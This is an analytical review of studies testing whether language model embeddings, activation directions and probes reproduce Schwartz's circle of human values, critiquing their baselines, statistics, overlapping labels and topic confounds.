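The high internal consistency of the embeddings is the least impressive part of the result. The three items on protecting nature have an alpha of 0.92, but they all mention nature or the natural environment, so their embeddings are bound to be similar. Three items about a single subject unrelated to values would probably be just as consistent.

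People's answers follow the same pattern. Across the 19 values, the alphas of Linq-Embed-Mistral and of people correlate at about 0.8, as calculated from the published figures. Humility has the lowest alpha in both (0.46 for the model and 0.47 for people), and protecting nature has the highest (0.92 and 0.83). Respondents are more consistent when the items resemble each other. This fits the view that questionnaires partly measure meaning, but some values may also be easier to describe precisely in three sentences.

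Repeated wording is a smaller problem for the 171 correlations between values, but it affects some of them. In eight of the pairs, the 2012 theory split both values from the same older one, as it did with the three kinds of universalism. The values in each of these pairs share vocabulary and lie close together in both the embeddings and the survey. Recalculating the 0.74 without these pairs would show how much they contribute to it. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) makes the general point that similarity between items reflects both the concept they measure and the words they share.

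The questionnaire might also have been in a model's training data. The PVQ-RR is freely available online, along with many articles about the theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they never told the models what they were trying to reconstruct and their best model is of moderate size. The first reason is weak. If two items were often listed under the same value in the training data, their embeddings could be closer as a result, whether or not anyone mentions the theory.

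Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 chat models on the PVQ-40, an older version with 40 items. When asked to reproduce an item from its number, the models produced text with an average similarity of 0.37 to the real item. A general definition of the relevant value was more similar, at 0.41, so most models had not memorized the items. They did better at filling in a missing keyword, succeeding 57% of the time, and scored 0.91 out of 1 at matching items to values.

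Han and colleagues count the last result as contamination, but it doesn't require remembering the questionnaire. Anyone who reads that having a good time is important to a woman can pick hedonism from a list of ten values. The evidence for word-for-word memorisation is weaker, though the amount memorised probably depends on the model. Over four questionnaires, GPT-5 scored 0.56 for reproducing items, while the average for all the models was 0.31. Researchers could settle the question for values by writing new portraits that have never been online and checking whether the circle of values remains.

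Random numbers are too weak a baseline to rule out any of these explanations. They contain no language, so beating them shows only that the model extracts some information from the items' wording. A count of the words that items share would be a harder baseline, and the methods that Arnulf and colleagues used in 2014 would be harder still. If those methods also scored around 0.7 on the PVQ-RR, the result would depend little on anything a modern language model has learned. If they scored 0.3, the difference would be evidence that the newer model represents meaning more finely, perhaps including the goals that the values express.

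An embedding model only converts sentences into numbers. It makes no choices, such as whether to give up a promotion to look after a friend. Yet its map of values comes about as close to the human one as replication conventions require. A chat model that produces a similar map has so far only matched the embedding model. Its map would be evidence of anything more only if it fit the human map better than an embedding of the same sentences does, or helped predict the chat model's choices.

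## The geometry of value directions inside models

Two studies published in 2026 looked for Schwartz's value circle in models' activations. Abootorabi and colleagues extracted directions for 20 values from 14 base models, and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* describes directions for ten values in three instruction-tuned models. In both studies, related values tend to have similar directions. But the fit with the circle is weaker than the published statistics suggest, and some of it may come from how people and other models labelled the texts.

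### From contrasting answers to a correlation

A direction inside a model consists of thousands of numbers, while a position on Schwartz's circle is an angle, so researchers can't compare the two directly. Representational similarity analysis, a method widely used in brain research, instead compares the relations between items. Researchers measure how similar each pair of items is in one system, do the same in the other, and correlate the two lists of similarities. The method requires only that both systems represent the same items.

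Abootorabi and colleagues started with 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value, and a neutral answer. About 97% came from 9,324 arguments that Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, and the rest came from psychological questionnaires. For example, one argument might be that cities should fund shelters because everyone deserves a safe place to sleep. The conclusion becomes a question about funding shelters, and the reason becomes an answer that expresses universalism. A language model then writes the neutral answer, such as an objection that shelters cost too much.

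The analysis has five steps:

1. For each value, sample 200 examples and set a tenth aside for testing. Use the rest to extract a direction, by averaging the differences in activations between the two kinds of answer.
2. Centre the 20 directions by subtracting their average, and rescale them to the same length.
3. Compute the cosine between every pair of directions, which gives 190 similarities.
4. Compute the similarity that the circle predicts for each pair, cos(18° × steps apart), on the assumption that the 20 values are evenly spaced.
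5. Rank both lists of 190 numbers and correlate the ranks.

Caring for others and universal concern are one step apart, so their predicted similarity is cos 18°, or 0.95. The predicted similarity is 0 for caring and tradition, which are five steps apart, and −1 for caring and power over people, which are ten steps apart.

The second step matters because the neutral answers are all objections of some kind. The researchers told the language model to use strategies such as disputing the facts, citing a counterexample or pointing to side effects. The differences in activations therefore partly reflect the difference between agreeing and objecting, and centring removes whatever part of this is common to all 20 values. The researchers checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid. Most of the failures either expressed the value or were too similar to the other answer.

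The even spacing and the position of the twentieth value, objectivity, don't come from Schwartz's theory, which has 19 values. Researchers who study values in text added objectivity between tolerance and self-direction after comparing several lists of values.

### Averaged and optimised directions

Abootorabi and colleagues tested seven methods, including the one described above, contrastive activation addition (CAA). Three others also start from the difference between activations on the two kinds of answer. SAS first translates the activations into a large set of more specific features, SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the CAA direction, and ODESteer moves them along a curved path. The remaining three, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, use the model's output to find a change to the activations that makes the model favour the value-expressing answer. To make the seven methods comparable,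 the researchers defined each method's direction as the average shift it causes in the activations.

The table gives the rank correlations with the theoretical matrix. The first row is a baseline that uses average activations on the value-expressing answers, without subtracting those on the neutral answers.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
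| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

Directions based on differences in activations somewhat resemble the circle, while those based on output barely do. On Qwen, though, the output-based directions steer the model towards the target value about as well. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the output-based methods find shortcuts. Many different changes to the activations can make a model choose the benevolent answer, and an optimiser stops at any that works, even if the model doesn't normally represent benevolence that way.

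The near-zero correlations could also be noise. If OPT produced a quite different benevolence direction from each new set of examples, the angle between its benevolence and power directions would mean little. Researchers can check this by extracting each direction twice, from separate sets of examples, and comparing the two versions. Abootorabi and colleagues don't report this comparison for any method.

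The raw baseline may also be too low. For raw activations, the average cosine within a family of related values is only 0.0009 higher than between opposing groups, compared with about 0.4 for SAS. This suggests that the raw similarities are all nearly equal because of something the texts share, which centring should remove. The extracted directions' advantage over raw activations may therefore come partly from centring.

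With CAA, larger models in the same family fit the circle better. The correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 as Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.30 and 0.41 as Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 12 billion. General ability doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest open models the researchers tested, scored 0.38, slightly below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. With raw activations, the correlation did not rise steadily with model size.

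Comparisons between model families are less reliable. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.20 for Falcon, 0.32 for Mistral, 0.37 for Llama 3.1 and 0.46 for Qwen3.5, and conclude that newer families typically organise values more faithfully. But in their comparison of methods, they report 0.50 for the same Llama model with the same method, which would put it ahead of Qwen. They don't explain the discrepancy.

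### How much a correlation of 0.51 shows

The best correlation on Qwen is 0.51, so the circle accounts for 26% (0.51²) of the variation in the ranks. Some variation is bound to remain unexplained, because even people's survey answers only approximate an evenly spaced circle.

A more serious problem is that a model can get a correlation of this size without arranging the values in a circle. Suppose a model distinguished only two groups of ten values. The values from self-direction round to societal security are mostly about oneself, and those from tradition round to universalism are mostly about other people and shared norms. If every pair within a group had a similarity of 1 and every mixed pair −1, the resulting table would have a rank correlation of 0.55 with the theoretical matrix, higher than any that Abootorabi and colleagues report. A table with four groups of five values in the right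 order, but no order within the groups, would have a correlation of 0.80.

This possibility is realistic, because people who sorted values into piles made roughly the same contrast between self and others. The values fall in roughly the expected order on the researchers' two-dimensional map, which suggests that their directions contain more than one contrast. The researchers could test this properly by removing the main contrast from both tables and checking whether the remaining similarities still decline with distance around the circle.

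The p-values make the evidence look far stronger than it is. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were really no relation. For the correlation of 0.51, Abootorabi and colleagues report 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which matches the standard formula

t = r√[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

with r = 0.51 and n = 190, giving t ≈ 8.1. The formula assumes 190 independent observations, but the 190 similarities come from only 20 directions. Each direction contributes to 19 of them, so an error in the direction for humility would affect 19 similarities at once.

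The usual remedy is a Mantel test. Researchers shuffle the names of the values in the table of similarities and recompute its correlation with the theoretical matrix, thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit the circle at least as well as the true names. Because each shuffle moves a value's whole row and column together, the test allows for the dependence among pairs. Abootorabi and colleagues don't report a Mantel test in the paper or its appendices, where they say that their p-values come from standard tests on 190 observations.

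The result of such a test can be roughly estimated by assuming that the 20 directions form a perfect circle, but with the values in random order. The correlation would reach 0.51 in fewer than one shuffle in 1,000, and 0.22 in about one in 50. The best result (0.51) would therefore probably remain significant, though with a p-value far larger than 10⁻¹³. The evidence for structure in the raw activations (0.22, with a reported p-value of 0.002) would be much weaker.

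It would also help to know the highest correlation a theory could have reached. If the measured similarities are noisy, even a perfect theory can't predict them exactly. Researchers estimate this limit, called a noise ceiling, by measuring the similarities twice. If two tables of similarities from separate examples correlated at 0.64, a perfect theory could be expected to correlate with either one at only √0.64, or 0.8. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their extraction on 200 new examples per value, so they could have calculated a noise ceiling, but they don't report one.

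The researchers chose the layer at which a simple rule best separated value-expressing from neutral answers. This is a strength of the study, because that criterion has nothing to do with how the values are arranged, so they were not selecting for a fit to the circle.

### Texts that express several values

Most of the data comes from arguments that usually have more than one label. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), annotators were to select between one and five values for each argument. Abootorabi and colleagues obtained 25,517 examples from 9,324 arguments, so each argument appears under at least 2.7 values on average. This overlap could make the directions for two values similar even if the model treats the values as unrelated.

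Suppose a model represents benevolence with a direction b and universalism with a direction u, which have the same length and are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Now suppose that 40% of the texts for each value also express the other. Averaging over the texts gives b + 0.4u for benevolence and u + 0.4b for universalism. The cosine between the averages is

(0.4 + 0.4) / (1 + 0.4²) = 0.69.

The similarity comes entirely from the mixture of texts. A model with 20 separate detectors could therefore appear to have a circle if people tended to give the same text neighbouring labels. When two samples share texts, their directions become even more alike, though this effect is probably small for common values, for which the researchers drew 200 examples from as many as 3,000.

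Whether the labels produce a circle depends on which values people assign together, and the examples in Mirzakhmedova and colleagues' paper are mixed. One argument is labelled with both caring and universal concern, which are neighbours. Another, about economic sanctions, is labelled with societal security and universal concern, which are seven steps apart and should oppose each other. Pairings like the second one would work against the circle and might be one reason the fit is imperfect. Researchers could count how often each pair of labels occurs together, correlate those counts with the theoretical matrix, and see how much of the circle remains in the directions after controlling for the counts, but neither study reports doing this.

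Abootorabi and colleagues ran three checks of their own, using all seven methods on the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for the two methods with the highest original correlations on Qwen and for raw activations.

| Data | CAA, Qwen | SAS, Qwen | Raw, Qwen | CAA, Llama | SAS, Llama | Raw, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
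| New examples | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrased | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| More single-label texts | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The first two checks show that the result doesn't depend on particular examples or phrases. They can't address the overlap, because a paraphrase of a text about both caring and justice is still about both.

The third check only partly addresses this problem. The researchers chose texts with a single label where they could, but some values had too few such texts, so only about half of the final texts had just one label. The correlations fell in every column, as expected if overlapping labels had raised them. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that the correlation for raw activations also fell, and attribute the drop to the different mix of texts. That is possible, but overlapping labels would also raise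 the similarities of raw activations, so the drop there doesn't show which explanation is right.

Overlapping labels could also explain the contrast with the output-based methods, because they could produce a circle in the averaged directions but not in the optimised ones. An average includes every value that its texts express, whereas optimisation can ignore most of a text as long as the resulting direction changes the answer. Overlap might even explain why larger models fit the circle better, since a model that represents each value more clearly would also reflect the mixture of values in the texts more clearly.

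Brain researchers face much the same problem. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) shows that estimating brain patterns by regression before comparing them can itself create similarities between them. According to *BrainIAK*, this happens when the patterns come from events close together in time, because unrelated fluctuations in the scanner signal last long enough to affect both patterns and make them look alike. The schedule of events therefore determines which patterns share noise, much as the table of labels determines which value directions share content.

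The study's test with a second theory, moral foundations theory, avoids most of this problem. This theory divides moral concerns into two families, with care and equality in one and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in the other. Abootorabi and colleagues collected 1,200 Reddit posts, 200 per concern, and kept only those for which at least three trained annotators had agreed on a single concern. With CAA, the average cosine was 0.10 higher within families than between them on both Qwen and Llama. The other methods based on differences in activations gave gaps of 0.04 to 0.09, and the output-based methods gave gaps of −0.03 to 0.03.

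This is the cleanest evidence in the study that the directions reflect relations between moral concerns, but it tests a much simpler structure than a circle. There are only 15 ways to divide six concerns into a pair and a group of four. Even if the theory's division fitted best, chance alone would produce that result one time in 15, and the usual standard is at most one in 20.

Controls can change the conclusions of such studies, as *Beyond Independent Labels* illustrates. Yeste and Rosso trained classifiers to detect 19 values in sentences and penalised mistakes according to how far apart the values were on Schwartz's circle. The penalty helped slightly, but no more than one based on a circle with the values in random order. Without that comparison, they might have credited Schwartz's order with the small gain. When they used the circle only to adjust the classifier's final choice of labels,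 Schwartz's order made the labels more consistent with his theory, while a random order and a table of which labels occur together did not.

### Directions with and without a value prompt

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues use a model's own answers in place of human arguments. They had each model answer 26,334 messages that real users had sent to chatbots, under two conditions. In the intrinsic condition, the model received no instruction about values. In the prompted condition, it received a system prompt to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten original values, with 500 wordings for each value.

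The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to judge whether each answer expressed the value. For example, when a user asks how to get a higher salary, an answer recommending promotions and measurable results counts as expressing achievement. They averaged the activations over all the words of each answer. For each condition, they then subtracted the average for answers that didn't express the value from the average for those that did, which gave each value an intrinsic direction and a prompted direction.

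The two directions for the same value generally overlap but are not identical, so the researchers split them into a shared axis, which captures what they have in common, and a difference axis, which captures how asking for the value changes its representation. If the two directions were arrows of equal length 60° apart, the shared axis would run halfway between them, 30° from each, and the difference axis would be at right angles to it.

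As mentioned earlier, the ten shared axes at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have 72.5% of their variance in two dimensions. Ten unrelated directions of equal length would have about 22% in any two dimensions after centring, so the shared axes are unusually flat. A flat layout need not be circular, so the researchers tested the order of the axes by fitting them to Schwartz's circle with Procrustes alignment. The table gives R² for the real axes, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the average R² for random directions and for the real axes with shuffled names.

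| Model (instruction-tuned) | Values fitted | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four groups | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Four groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four groups | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ten values | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ten values | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ten values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

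The R² values of 0.60 to 0.71 for the four groups are only modest evidence of alignment, though the researchers call it strong, because four groups are easy to fit. If rotations and reflections don't count, n items can be arranged around a circle in (n − 1)!/2 different orders, which is only three for four items. With four points at the corners of a square, R² is 1 for the correct order and 0.25 for each of the other two, so a random order would score 0.5 on average and be exactly right a third of the time.

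Matching the order of ten values around a circle is a much harder test, because there are 181,440 possible orders. In two of the three models, the shared axes fit no better than random directions, or better by less than 0.01. In all three, they fit better than the same axes with shuffled names. This second comparison is more relevant to the order of the values, because it keeps the layout the same and changes only which value is where. It suggests that the order isn't random, although the circle still describes the layout poorly.

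The paper gives average scores for the shuffles, with narrow margins of error, but not the share of shuffles that fit as well as the real names. A few shuffles could easily score above 0.29 even though the average is 0.17. There are only 181,440 possible orders, so a computer could try every one and calculate an exact p-value.

The difference axes form no recognisable circle, and two dimensions account for much less of their variance. The researchers take this contrast as evidence that the shared part carries the meaning of the values. A related result helps explain the contrast. When they subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value, the ten resulting vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48, so much of what a prompt adds is the same whichever value it names. The researchers link this common part to obeying instructions, because adding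 it to a model's activations also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Overlapping labels could also explain why only the shared axes resemble a circle. Advice to be patient with a difficult neighbour might count as benevolent, universalist and conformist. If the same overlap occurs in both conditions, it would affect both the intrinsic and the prompted directions, so it would appear in the shared axes and largely cancel out in the difference axes. The prompted answers are less affected because each value has its own prompts, but an answer written to express benevolence may still also express universalism.

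Some of the structure may even come from GPT-4o-mini's labels. Its prompt describes it as an expert on Schwartz's theory, and it may have learned from articles about the theory which values go together. It agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of a sample, so its labels are reasonable. But if both it and the annotators tend to label universalism wherever they label benevolence, the directions will reflect their understanding of values as well as the studied model's.

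### What instruction tuning changes

For Qwen3.5-9B, every method gave a lower correlation on the instruction-tuned model than on the base model. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "value geometry drift" and suggest that further training conflicts with rich internal representations of values.

The agreement between methods adds limited evidence because they all used the same pair of models and similar data, and SphericalSteer starts from the CAA direction. Companies train their chat models differently, so one pair can't establish a general effect of instruction tuning. Han, Lim and colleagues found some structure in three instruction-tuned models, but they don't report the same geometric test on the base versions.

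Even a general drop would not mean that tuned models know less about values. *Representation Biases* (2026) describes a small neural network trained to detect an easy feature and a hard feature of its input. Both matter equally for the task, but the easy one accounts for much more of the variance in the network's activations. Similarities computed from these activations would mostly reflect the easy feature, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had barely learned the hard one.

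Instruction tuning might have a similar effect on values. It trains a model to represent features that are less useful to a base model, such as whether an answer is helpful or suitable for an assistant. If these features come to dominate the activations, the differences between value-expressing and neutral answers will reflect them too. Centring removes only what all the values share. If a tuned model represents caring answers as more suitable than power-seeking ones, that difference would remain in its value directions, and a ranking by suitability need not follow the circle. The information about values could be intact but account for a smaller share of the variance. To find out, researchers would have to test whether they can read the values from the tuned model's activations as accurately as from the base model's.

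## Reading values from activations with probes

Probes come closer than a map of value directions to testing whether a model can tell benevolence from power in an unfamiliar text, because researchers train them on some texts and apply them to others. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on abstract descriptions of values and found that they also worked on stories about particular events. They conclude that language models genuinely understand values, but whether that follows depends on what a successful probe can show.

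### How a probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A probe with weights of (0.5, 1, 0.2) and a constant of −0.4 gives the activation (2, −1, 3) a score of (0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + (0.2 × 3) − 0.4 = 0.2. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the scores match the labels on a set of texts as closely as possible, while the language model stays the same. The weights also define a direction in activation space, so training a probe is another way to find a value direction.

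Even high accuracy on new texts is evidence only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can accurately detect properties a model doesn't need for its task. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues proposed testing whether a model uses information by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

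*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes detect concepts partly through directions that have little effect on a model's later computations. Probes restricted to directions with large effects detected concepts almost as well and were much better at steering the model.

### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so its accuracy on this control task shows how much it can memorise.

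A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network did about as well on the real labels (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its high accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

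Researchers generally accepted the need for a baseline, but some disagreed with using the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task may be too unlike real language because it gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb.

A control task also can't detect that a probe has learned the wrong property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains why accuracy can't either. Suppose one probe gives restaurant reviews 1 point for good service, and another gives 1 point for good service plus half a point for good food. Under the second probe, reviews with good service score 1 or 1.5 and the rest score 0 or 0.5. Both probes therefore separate good from bad service with perfect accuracy, even though the second also measures food.

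Klein trained probes on reviews in which the verdicts on food and service agreed 90% of the time, then changed only what the reviews said about food. Among probes that detected good service about equally well, changing the food comments moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in one model, and by 25% to 63% in another. The systematic effect mostly disappeared when food and service were unrelated in the training data. A probe's scores therefore depend heavily on which features occur together in its training texts.

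Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) give a more extreme demonstration in *Probing the Probes*, using an image classifier. They collected pictures without horses that a horse probe had misclassified as containing them, and used these as the positive examples for a second probe. The second probe detected real horses nearly as well as the first, although its training pictures contained none. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

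### From descriptions to stories

Zhang and colleagues studied patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about the value and 400 unrelated ones. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4o wrote these explanations, but according to the appendix, each model wrote its own.

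GPT-4o scored every word of these explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it evoked the value. The researchers trained linear probes on 90% of the explanations to predict these scores from each layer's activations. For each value, they kept the probe that did best on the remaining 10%, usually one from a middle layer. A text's overall score is the average of its words' scores.

The researchers ran three tests on six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The first used abstract descriptions like those in the training data. The second used stories and other accounts of concrete events, some written by GPT-4o and others taken from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. In one story, children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, which suggests curiosity without naming it. The third used text that the models wrote in response to such stories. The researchers treat this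 text as reasoning about decisions.

If the probes are specific, the courage probe should score texts about courage higher than the other nine probes do. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-8B, calculated from the published results.

| Texts | Matching probe | Other probes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract descriptions | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Stories | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reasoning about decisions | 0.29 | 0.13 |

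The same pattern appeared in all six models. Each of the three tests used ten sets of texts per model, and the matching probe had the highest average score on all 180 sets. The next table shows its average lead over the next-best probe, as a share of its own score.

| Model | Descriptions | Stories | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 32% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24% | 21% | 22% |
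| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 25% | 22% |

The result for stories matters most because it rules out a probe that detects only the name of its value. A probe that detected only abstract talk about values would also fail, because it could not distinguish courage from equality.

The third test is easier than its name suggests. The prompt in the appendix is to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value", which encourages the kind of abstract language the probes were trained on. That may be why the scores for reasoning are close to those for descriptions, while those for stories are lower.

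The probes also do less well at picking out texts about their own values. In Qwen3-4B, the courage probe gave stories about integrity an average score of 0.24 and stories about courage only 0.19. The probes for equality, discipline, curiosity and rest also scored the integrity stories higher than stories about their own values. A search for courageous behaviour in this collection using the courage probe would therefore mostly return stories about other values.

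### Steering with the probes

Zhang and colleagues also added each probe's direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model read a text. For descriptions and stories, they asked the model whether the text was related to the value. For choices, they gave the model a scenario with two possible actions, one of which expressed the value, and asked what it would do.

Adding the direction made the models more likely to call a story relevant and to choose the action that expressed the value, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Judgements of abstract descriptions hardly changed. The researchers suggest that abstract concepts may act as stable anchors that resist interference, or may lie in "safe regions" of the model's representations, where a shift of this size has no visible effect.

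A simpler explanation is that the descriptions left little room for change. The models were almost certain that each one was relevant or irrelevant. For stories and choices, the researchers had removed the items on which a model was already nearly certain, but they kept such items among the descriptions. Suppose steering adds a fixed amount to z in the standard formula for the probability of a "yes":

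P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Adding 1 to z raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.6%. The same increase in z would therefore noticeably raise the probabilities for the stories but barely raise those for the descriptions, even if the model represented both in the same way. Researchers could check this by comparing the changes in z, or by writing descriptions as ambiguous as the stories.

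The positive results show that the directions affect the model's answers, not only that the information is present. But for the stories, the model only had to say whether a text was *related* to a value, and a text can be related to a value by violating it. In one example, a critic praises a mediocre book to protect her career. When steered towards integrity, Qwen3-8B changed its answer from "no" to "yes" and explained that the critic might be compromising her integrity. In another, a scientist persists out of ego, "not by courage", and steering made the model call the story related to courage because it mentions courage.

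The choices are better evidence, since the model has to select an action. However, the prompt that generated the scenarios listed the action expressing the value as option A, so unless the order was swapped, a direction that favoured the first option would produce the same result. A random direction and the directions for other values would also be useful comparisons. The experiments measured only the targeted value, so they don't show whether other values also changed.

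### Values or topics?

Zhang and colleagues describe their results as "genuine value understanding". The probes' transfer from descriptions to stories resembles recognising a value in a case that doesn't name it, but the probes could have transferred by detecting topics. Descriptions of patriotism mention nations, loyalty and sacrifice, and so do stories about soldiers. A probe that detects these topics would give similar scores to a story about a volunteer who enlists to defend his country and a story about one who despises the country and enlists for the pay.

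Every sentence about a value in the training data had to contain the value's name, while the published example of an unrelated sentence describes wildflowers and children playing by a pond. Courage, danger and praise of good character occurred together in the texts about courage and were probably rare in the others, so the probe could succeed in training without separating them. Klein's probes picked up the wrong property in the same situation.

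Some of the results also suggest that the probes may be detecting topics. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, the cooperation probe responded more strongly to descriptions of individualism than any other wrong probe did. The two values conflict, but both concern how a person relates to a group, and a description of one may well mention the other by contrast. The researchers also compared the probes' scores for stories with ratings by three leading chat models. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.93. In each of the four models they tested this way, the correlation was highest for satiety, which is much easier to identify from subject matter, such as food and fullness, than integrity is.

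Another problem is that GPT-4o generated the sentences, scored the words and wrote many of the test stories. If it has a characteristic way of writing about courage, the probes could learn that style. The stories from public sources reduce this risk, but the paper doesn't report their matched and mismatched scores separately. The choice of prompt can also matter. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions meant to capture whether a model detects that it is being tested. The average cosine between directions built from different wordings was only 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for the same wording.

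The study's ten values also differ from Schwartz's. Curiosity and individualism are close to self-direction, and equality is close to universalism, but satiety and rest are bodily states that Schwartz's circle doesn't include. The study therefore can't show whether the probes reproduce the circle, even if they detect values correctly.

Several controls would show how much of the result is about values:

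- **Edited stories.** Change the motive and keep the subject. The probe's score should fall when the volunteer enlists for the pay, and should stay the same when the army becomes a fire brigade and the motive doesn't change.
- **A cruder baseline.** *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes comparing a probe with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between two sets of texts. For values, this could be a probe trained on simple word vectors. If it transferred to stories just as well, the transfer would not depend on anything a modern model computes.
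- **Balanced training texts.** Include texts that discuss danger without courage and courage without danger, written and scored by people.
- **Removal.** Delete the courage information from the activations and check whether the model becomes worse at judging courage but not at other tasks.

Testing a probe on texts from a new source does not rule out that it relies on surface features. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that value probes trained on StackExchange questions worked almost as well on Yahoo Answers questions, and presents this as evidence against surface features. But both sets of questions were about climate, so the subject matter stayed the same.

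### Naming the value in a text

A more direct test of recognition is to ask the model. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 21 instruction-tuned models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values, and asked them to rank the three values that best fit each text. The analysis excludes one model that often failed to give a usable answer. The other 20 ranked the correct value first 68.3% of the time and in their top three 89.2% of the time.

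These figures probably overstate how well the models would do on ordinary writing, because the researchers used only texts that two other language models had labelled with the same value. They treated that value as the correct answer. Two people then labelled each text independently. They chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, and an individual person's label matched the correct answer 78.1% of the time. The average model scored somewhat lower than that, while the best, Gemma 4 26B, reached 85.9%. Because the answer key came from language models, Gemma's higher score doesn't show that it recognises values better than people do.

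Unclear texts also cannot explain most of the errors, because the models were only 70.6% accurate on the 611 texts for which both people confirmed the correct answer.

When the models were wrong, they chose a neighbouring value on the circle 50.9% of the time. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among the texts it got wrong, which preserved any general preference for particular labels. Neighbours made up 24.4% of the shuffled errors. Opposite values made up 6.4% of the real errors and 10.8% of the shuffled ones.

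This pattern fits the circle, but a model could produce it without representing conflicts between motives. Neighbouring values are similar in meaning, so a model with ten blurred categories would also confuse neighbours most often. The direction of the errors is more informative.

| Two neighbouring values | First mistaken for second | Second mistaken for first |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism and benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
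| Conformity and security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition and conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation and hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Stimulation and hedonism seem to have an unclear border. In the other three pairs, the confusion runs mostly one way, as if one category had absorbed part of the other. For example, in the texts that most models got wrong, the models tended to mistake concern for everyone (universalism) for care for particular people (benevolence). Distance on the circle can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

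The prompt may explain some of the models' errors, because it named the values without defining them, while the human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. Schwartz's benevolence, for example, is narrower than the everyday word, which includes kindness to strangers. A model could therefore understand the text and still choose the wrong label. Repeating the test with definitions would show how many of the errors come from leaving them out.

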